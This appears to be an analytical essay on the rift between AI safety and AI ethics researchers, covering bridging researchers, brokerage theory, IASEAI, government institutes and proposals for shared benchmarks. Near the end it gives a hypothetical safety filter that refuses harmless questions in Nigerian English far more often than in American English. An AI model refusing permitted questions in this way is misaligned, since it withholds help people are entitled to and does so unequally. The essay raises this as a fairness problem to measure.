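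Häggström complains that ethics researchers who dismiss existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it. He suggests psychological reasons for the dismissal, including a political outlook in which every problem is a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay. Even if he is right about why some people dismiss existential risk, they could still be correct to do so. Likewise, the safety community's views could be correct even if Gebru and Torres's history of that community is accurate.

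### First-person accounts

Bridging researchers have published very little about how each side received them. The two most useful accounts are by ÓhÉigeartaigh, probably from autumn 2023, and Häggström, from June 2024. Both researchers are closer to safety than to ethics. ÓhÉigeartaigh directs a Cambridge programme on AI strategy, safety and governance, while Häggström says he hoped to work in both fields but made most of his intellectual contributions in safety. A researcher based in ethics might describe the two communities differently.

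Sean_o_h describes hostility on both sides. He writes that some prominent ethics researchers are hostile to effective altruists but others are not, and that AI ethics is at least as divided internally as effective altruism. He also tells ethics colleagues that a few "hardcore safety people" will always see work on justice or bias as a waste of time. He doesn't think either group has to be won over, as long as enough other people cooperate. His encouraging examples include his own papers with Cave and a new project by Haydn Belfield and Kerry McInerney.

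Participants in the same forum discussion debated whether critics such as Lazar were potential collaborators or opponents. One thought Lazar was too firmly opposed to effective altruism for much hope of collaboration, but Sean_o_h thought Jess Whittlestone's online exchanges with him had been productive. Others disagreed about whether Gebru's harsher criticism made her a less promising partner than Lazar, since one participant valued the technical skill of researchers in her camp.

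These are the impressions of a few people on a forum for effective altruists. Lazar's 2024 grant from Survival and Flourishing is evidence against the pessimistic view of him. Someone can dislike effective altruism and still want to work on AI safety.

Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, though he had expected both sides to accuse each other equally of stealing attention. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never complained about ethics researchers' work, only about being told to stop talking about extinction. He mentions exceptions, including a snide remark by Yudkowsky in 2020.

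Häggström's comparison covers what people say, but one community may also put pressure on another in other ways. A well-funded community can draw students and journalists away from a poorer one without asking anyone to be quiet. The poorer community may have few ways to respond except public criticism.

The ethics side has also disappointed other forum users. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors* calls researchers like Gebru natural allies of effective altruists and urges support for her, then quotes her dismissing "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit". Her remark rebuffs a movement rather than a person who had tried to work in both fields.

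### Criticism and exclusion

Harsh criticism of a researcher's argument is different from exclusion, which means losing an invitation, a grant, a citation or a job for associating with the other side. The criticized researcher can still publish, speak and apply for jobs. People can easily confuse the two when the criticism is public and unpleasant.

Some of the sharpest exchanges took place at debates whose organisers had invited people from both sides. At a public debate in June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued that existential risk from AI is real, while the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called it "just science fiction". Häggström debated the ethics researcher Virginia Dignum that October and was unimpressed by her arguments.

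There appear to be no publicly documented cases of a researcher being excluded for bridging the two fields. The best-known job loss in this area is that of Timnit Gebru, an ethics researcher. According to TIME's *Timnit Gebru*, she left Google in 2020 after refusing to take her name off a paper that attributed biases in language models to a decision to put speed ahead of safety. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Her dispute was with the company over ethics research, and neither community was punishing her for working with the other.

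Some barriers affect anyone who lacks the right contacts. Transformer reports that new members of the Alignment Forum must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told the magazine that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows. These barriers would probably hinder ethics researchers as well as safety researchers from unfamiliar universities.

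There is also evidence that both communities include researchers who bridge them. According to the MINT Lab, Lazar gave keynote talks on the same day in December 2024 at two workshops of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, one on pluralistic alignment and the other on algorithmic fairness. He has also written about infrastructure for AI agents with Alan Chan and Markus Anderljung, who both work on the governance of advanced AI. But Lazar was already a well-known professor, so his invitations are weak evidence of how either community treats a doctoral student.

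The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that exclusion is rare, because committees seldom explain why they didn't invite someone, and a junior researcher who suspects the reason has little to gain by publishing it. Confidential interviews or funders' records of rejected applications would be better evidence.

### Has the tone changed?

In November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently started working on safety at OpenAI, said in a talk that the AI safety and AI ethics communities "despise each other". The dispute became much more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were themselves trying to reduce harm from AI, and who thought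 the letter focused too much on speculative risks and disregarded the harm that companies were already causing.

By around early 2025, some observers thought the communities were moving closer. *The current AI strategic landscape*, another forum post, describes ethics researchers as increasingly sharing safety concerns, and safety researchers as paying more attention to social problems they had once played down. This is one person's impression, but it fits with the proposals by Harding and Kirk-Giannini in 2025 and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh in 2026. However, Baum and others had already called for cooperation before the pause letter.

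Criticism has not softened. In November 2026, Silva and Oduro argued that safety had become the dominant way to assess AI, "overshadowing AI ethics" through political and financial influence. Critics of the pause letter had complained mainly about speculation and misplaced attention, whereas Silva and Oduro describe a safety field that is larger and richer and has already won much of the argument about what matters. If they are right, the risk of co-optation has grown, because the safety community now has less need to accept ethics researchers' terms to work with them.

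These texts come from different people writing for different audiences, so they can't show whether anyone's attitude has changed. It would be more informative to compare what the same researchers said about the other community in 2023 and in 2026, including both signatories and critics of the pause letter.

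## Can shared institutions replace individual brokers?

If Ines left research, the fairness and alignment groups she connects would lose their only link. A conference, laboratory or government institute could keep the groups in touch no matter who left, but only if its members did more than attend the same events.

### Why brokers lose their position

A broker can lose her position by doing the job well. Once Ines has explained each group's work to the other, their members may write to each other directly. She can also lose it if one group suspects that she favours the other or is holding something back. Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom (2011), in *Stabilizing brokerage*, call brokerage fragile and identify three mechanisms that can stabilise it: social isolation, broker capture and organisational grafting. Each depends on supporting institutions, so even an individual broker needs institutional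 support to keep her position.

A socially isolated broker belongs to neither group, so neither has much reason to suspect favouritism. For example, a national academy of sciences might pay a mediator to run private meetings between safety and ethics researchers, on condition that the mediator never publishes on either field's problems. But someone who has to stay out of both communities will struggle to learn what their members leave out of their papers, and much of a broker's usefulness comes from knowing this.

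Capture means the broker comes to serve one side. Suppose an AI company hires Ines to consult ethics researchers about its models. The company trusts her because it pays her, and the ethics researchers know whose interests she serves, so the arrangement could last for years. But she would probably pass on the researchers' criticism to the company more freely than she would tell them bad news about it.

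Grafting builds the connection into an organisation. The same company could create a permanent post for an ethics researcher, require that person's signature on every safety evaluation, let them publish without approval, and hire a successor when they leave. Golub and colleagues suggest that grafting may be the most stable and effective of the three, but also the most demanding for institutions. A job at an AI company could be capture or grafting, depending on who can dismiss the researcher, who approves their papers and whether the post continues after they leave. An employer can also undo a graft, and some members of the 90-person team that Google moved out of DeepMind feared this would happen.

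### Brokers who introduce people

In 1908 the sociologist Georg Simmel described the *tertius gaudens*, a third party who benefits from standing between two others. David Obstfeld contrasted this with the *tertius iungens*, "the third who joins", who introduces people or helps those who already know each other to work together. AcaWiki's *Social networks, the tertius iungens orientation, and involvement in innovation* summarises his 2005 study of a division of a Detroit carmaker that was designing a new car. Obstfeld surveyed the division's 440 professional employees, of whom 152 replied, and asked how involved people had been in 73 innovations. People had been more involved if they were more inclined to bring colleagues together, and also if their contacts knew one another. The second finding looks like the opposite of Burt's result.

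The two results can both be right, because Burt's judges rated ideas while Obstfeld measured who took part in carrying them out. Contacts in separate groups may supply more ideas, whereas a close-knit group can act on one. That would also explain why the good ideas in the company Burt studied were so seldom acted on. A weakness in Obstfeld's evidence is that the close-knit networks may have resulted from the work, since working on an innovation introduces people to each other.

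Obstfeld also distinguishes brokers who make an introduction and leave from those who keep coordinating. Brokers between safety and ethics are probably more useful at first if they keep coordinating. If Ines introduces an alignment researcher to a fairness auditor and then leaves, they may discover in their first draft that they mean different things by "robust", and give up. By staying, she can translate for them until they no longer need her help.

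Ines may get little credit for introducing people. According to AcaWiki, Obstfeld suggests that joining people need not be self-sacrificing, since it can give the joiner more say in how an organisation uses its resources. Colleagues in a car company can see who brought a team together, but if Ines introduces two people from different research communities, their paper doesn't carry her name, and a hiring committee will never know what she did. A funder could correct this by asking applicants which collaborations they have started and checking with the people involved.

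The same broker may sometimes relay information between people and sometimes introduce them to each other. *How Do Brokers Broker?*, a study of emails inside an organisation, found that brokers tended to relay information in short-term exchanges, but to introduce people to each other when the broker had long-term relationships with them. If bridging researchers behave similarly, a one-day workshop will produce fewer introductions than a project lasting several years.

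### People who belong to both groups

A broker may have only a slight connection to each group. Vedres and Stark (2010), in *Structural Folds*, studied a different position, the overlap between two cohesive groups, which they call a structural fold. People there are "multiple insiders" who know both groups' work well. Krackhardt saw such a person as bound by two sets of expectations, but Vedres and Stark emphasise the benefit. They argue that people create the most original ideas by recombining what both groups have, which takes close familiarity with each, so a broker cannot simply import these ideas from another group.

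Vedres and Stark tested the idea on business groups in Hungary as state socialism gave way to a market economy. They used the names of 72,766 senior managers and board members to work out which of the country's 1,696 largest companies shared personnel in each year from 1987 to 2001. Groups of companies with more structural folds had faster revenue growth, but were also more likely to break up. Groups split and reunited along lines that the researchers could trace across the years, instead of their members simply scattering.

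Revenue is very different from research, but the result suggests caution in judging joint laboratories by how long they last. A laboratory that closes after five years may have succeeded if its former members continue to write together elsewhere. Vedres and Stark also cite Uzzi and Spiro's study of Broadway musicals, which found that teams mixing old partners with new ones were more likely to innovate than teams of strangers or teams that never changed. A funder might therefore ask an established safety–ethics team to bring in someone new for its second project.

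An overlap of several people is also less fragile than a single broker. Suppose an alignment group and a fairness group have six members each, and everyone has coauthored papers with everyone else in their own group. If Ines is the only person in both, each group has five other members, and all 25 pairs between them depend on her for their connection. If three people belong to both groups, each group has three other members, which makes nine pairs. Each pair then has three possible intermediaries, so any one of the three could leave without breaking a connection.

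Co-authorship data can exaggerate how common such overlaps are. Ines, for example, appears to belong to two cohesive groups after writing only one paper with each. Real structural folds in AI research would be people who had written repeatedly with both groups. Vedres and Stark mention another kind of overlap, joint appointments in university departments, which is easier to identify.

The number of ties the communities need depends on their purpose. Golub and the economist Matthew Jackson modelled people who form opinions by averaging those of their contacts. They found that homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, slows agreement, while the density of the network makes no difference. Homophily doesn't matter when something spreads by simple contagion, as news might.

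A simplified version with two equal communities shows why. Suppose everyone repeatedly revises an opinion, such as how much of a testing budget should go to catastrophic risks. Each person gives a total weight of h to the average opinion in their own community and 1 − h to the average in the other. If S and E are the two averages, the next safety average is hS + (1 − h)E and the next ethics average is hE + (1 − h)S. Subtracting one from the other shows that each round multiplies the gap by 2h − 1, so after t rounds:

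gap_t = (2h − 1)^t × gap_0

If people repeatedly average their views with those of others, the gap between the two communities takes 35 rounds to halve when people give 99% of the weight to their own community, and four rounds when they give it 90%. A handful of brokers could therefore spread the news that a popular benchmark is faulty, but bringing the communities' priorities closer would take much more contact. Even that would fail if people stopped taking the other community's views into account because they thought its premises were wrong.

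### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most direct attempt to give the two communities a shared institution. It grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with the association. The computer scientist Stuart Russell chaired a steering committee that first met in May 2024, and IASEAI became a nonprofit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members.

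IASEAI held its first conference in Paris on February 6–7, 2025, shortly before the French government's AI summit. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* names Geoffrey Hinton as a keynote speaker and Yoshua Bengio among the other prominent researchers there. The second conference took place at UNESCO House in Paris on February 24–26, 2026. It included a full-day workshop on governance, announced in Werner's (2026) *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended.

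An ethics researcher might reasonably ask whether the safety side has captured the association. Russell, its president, has long warned about losing control of advanced AI. According to the profile *Mark Nitzberg*, the interim executive director also runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell founded. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, lists a $1.95 million grant to the association in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026). The grant is for general support rather than a particular programme, but an association that relied on one donor for most of its budget would still have reason to avoid offending that donor.

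The association has also given ethics researchers formal roles. Its advisory committee on community matters includes Margaret Mitchell, who once led Google's ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. Another member is Sasha Luccioni, whose TED talk Roytburg and Miller cite as a sign of how explicit the divide has become. Advisers have less power than the people who control the budget or the conference programme, but an organisation concerned only with safety would probably not have chosen these three.

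It is less clear whether members of the two communities write papers together there. In July 2026, the association published the Proceedings of IASEAI Conference, which lists 58 papers. They include a test of whether models can act stealthily, a proposed treaty against building superintelligence too early, a study of bias in content that combines text and images, and a comparison of AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. IASEAI therefore accepts work from both communities, but most of these titles would also fit at a venue devoted to safety or ethics alone. A few seem to need both kinds of expertise, such as a paper on testing how safely chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis.

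Roytburg and Miller point out that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. People at the same event can also separate by choosing different sessions. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a 2026 panel on AI, human values and social norms, whose speakers included staff of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the human-rights group WITNESS. An alignment researcher deciding which values a model should follow would have had good reason to attend, but could just as easily have gone to a technical session.

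People in the same room may still not talk. Golub and two colleagues ran a field experiment in which people had three days to get information from an adviser. Low-ability participants were 55% less likely to ask when needing the information would suggest low ability. When the participant and adviser were not socially close, fear of giving that impression was the main deterrent. A safety researcher who has never heard of a standard fairness measure may likewise prefer not to ask about it at a reception with people who use it every day.

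Researchers could use the proceedings to check whether the association is creating collaborations. They would look up the authors' earlier publications, count the papers with at least one author from each community, and see whether those coauthors had written together before. IASEAI was not among the twelve conferences in Roytburg and Miller's network, so their figures don't measure its effect.

### Government institutes and workshops

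Government AI institutes can pay researchers a salary, which a conference cannot. Britain's AI Safety Institute, launched at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, employed people to study AI's effects on society as well as people to test models for dangerous capabilities. This resembles organisational grafting, because the connection belongs to the institute and doesn't depend on one researcher's friendships. But a psychologist who measures how persuasive a chatbot is may have no connection to the ethics community, so a societal-impact team doesn't by itself bring the two communities together.

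A government can also change an institute's purpose. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute could still study some harms to society, but a fairness researcher would have had less reason to apply for a job there. The American government also removed "safety" from its institute's name that year. Grafting therefore protects a connection against one person's departure, but not against a change of policy.

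Workshops are cheaper and easier to start. At SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language models at the NeurIPS conference, the morning included talks on interpretability, robustness and jailbreaking, and the afternoon covered culture and law (SoLaR, *List of accepted papers*). Anyone who stayed all day heard about both kinds of problem, but a safety specialist could have left at lunch without missing much in their own field. One morning talk, on making advanced AI safe in many languages, was relevant to both communities, because a safeguard that works only in English leaves speakers of other languages less protected.

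A joint doctoral programme could form deeper ties, because students would have years to learn both fields and would meet supervisors from each. It would also reach people at the stage when many of the most interdisciplinary biomedical researchers stopped publishing. But it could make matters worse if it trained students for jobs that don't exist. A programme that gave each student two supervisors and guaranteed a few years of funding after graduation would protect students better than one that only added an ethics course to a safety degree.

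### Shared benchmarks, joint venues and combined methods

Roytburg and Miller recommend three ways to bring the communities together, one of which is to build shared benchmarks. Safety researchers often attack a model to find catastrophic failures, while ethics researchers audit systems for bias. A joint benchmark might require a model both to resist jailbreaking and to treat different groups fairly.

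A benchmark would make engineers consider safety and fairness together if it measured whose harmless questions a safety filter refuses, but not if it only reported a jailbreak score beside an unrelated bias score. Suppose a filter stops 98% of jailbreaks but also refuses 12% of harmless questions in Nigerian English, compared with 3% in American English. A jailbreak test would record the 98%, but neither it nor a separate test for gender stereotypes would detect the unequal refusals.

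There is little evidence that joint benchmarks would connect safety and ethics researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both literatures study the faults of benchmarks, so a joint one would probably interest both fields. But one team could build it alone, and thousands of engineers could run it without speaking to an ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller themselves mention critics who call it "safetywashing" to use benchmark scores as stand-ins for values. A fairness score added to a safety test could draw the same complaint, especially if a company used it to avoid an audit of how people use the system.

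Roytburg and Miller also want conferences to create joint tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both backgrounds. They argue that separate conferences, funders and departments sustain the divide, but they did not test this. Silva and Oduro's counts give some reason to doubt the claim about conferences, since most safety and ethics papers already appear at the same general conferences on machine learning and language, which most of these researchers have attended for years.

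The co-authorship rule would also often fail to connect safety and ethics researchers. A computer scientist who designs fairness metrics could satisfy it by writing with a sociologist from FAccT, without involving any safety researcher. An alignment engineer and a fairness engineer who wrote a paper together would break the rule, even though their work would connect the two fields. Some teams would probably add a colleague's name just to qualify. The rule would then add ties to a co-authorship network whether or not people had worked together, so the network could not be used to judge the rule's success.

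Mixed review panels have better support, because reviewers trained in one discipline may partly explain why interdisciplinary proposals did worse at the Australian Research Council. Organisers could test the idea by sending the same submissions to a mixed panel and a single-field panel and comparing the decisions. They would also need to choose pairings carefully. *Not all bridges are equal* advises researchers to seek diverse collaborators but warns that two people who are too far apart to find common ground can't draw on each other's knowledge. Two statisticians from opposite communities might be a better first pairing than a philosopher of justice and an expert on computer chips.

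The remaining proposal is to combine methods, so that each community's tools help solve the other's problems. Roytburg and Miller suggest using participatory design, from ethics, to decide which human values a system should follow, and methods for supervising complex AI, from safety, to make the system follow them. For instance, tenants could help decide when a housing association's chatbot is putting unfair pressure on someone who owes rent. Safety researchers, who might otherwise look for the wrong thing, could then train a second model to detect that pressure in more conversations than people could read. The association might never learn how often it happened without this monitoring.

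This proposal would do the most to create people who know both fields well, but it is also the most likely to slow them down. Leahey and colleagues found that scientists lost less productivity when they kept the same collaborators, so a grant for one joint paper would fund the hardest part of the collaboration and end before the team saw the benefit. Funding the same team for two or three projects would make more sense, even if the first produced little.

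Roytburg and Miller also propose that ethics audits use interpretability methods from safety research. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud. An interpretability researcher might find a signal inside the model that responds to evidence that a claimant is an immigrant. An auditor could then suppress the signal, see whether the model chose different claimants, and ask whether those it had wrongly chosen before had lost money while they waited. Outside auditors could do this only if the agency or its supplier gave them access to the model's internals, and neither a conference nor a shared grant can force either to do so.
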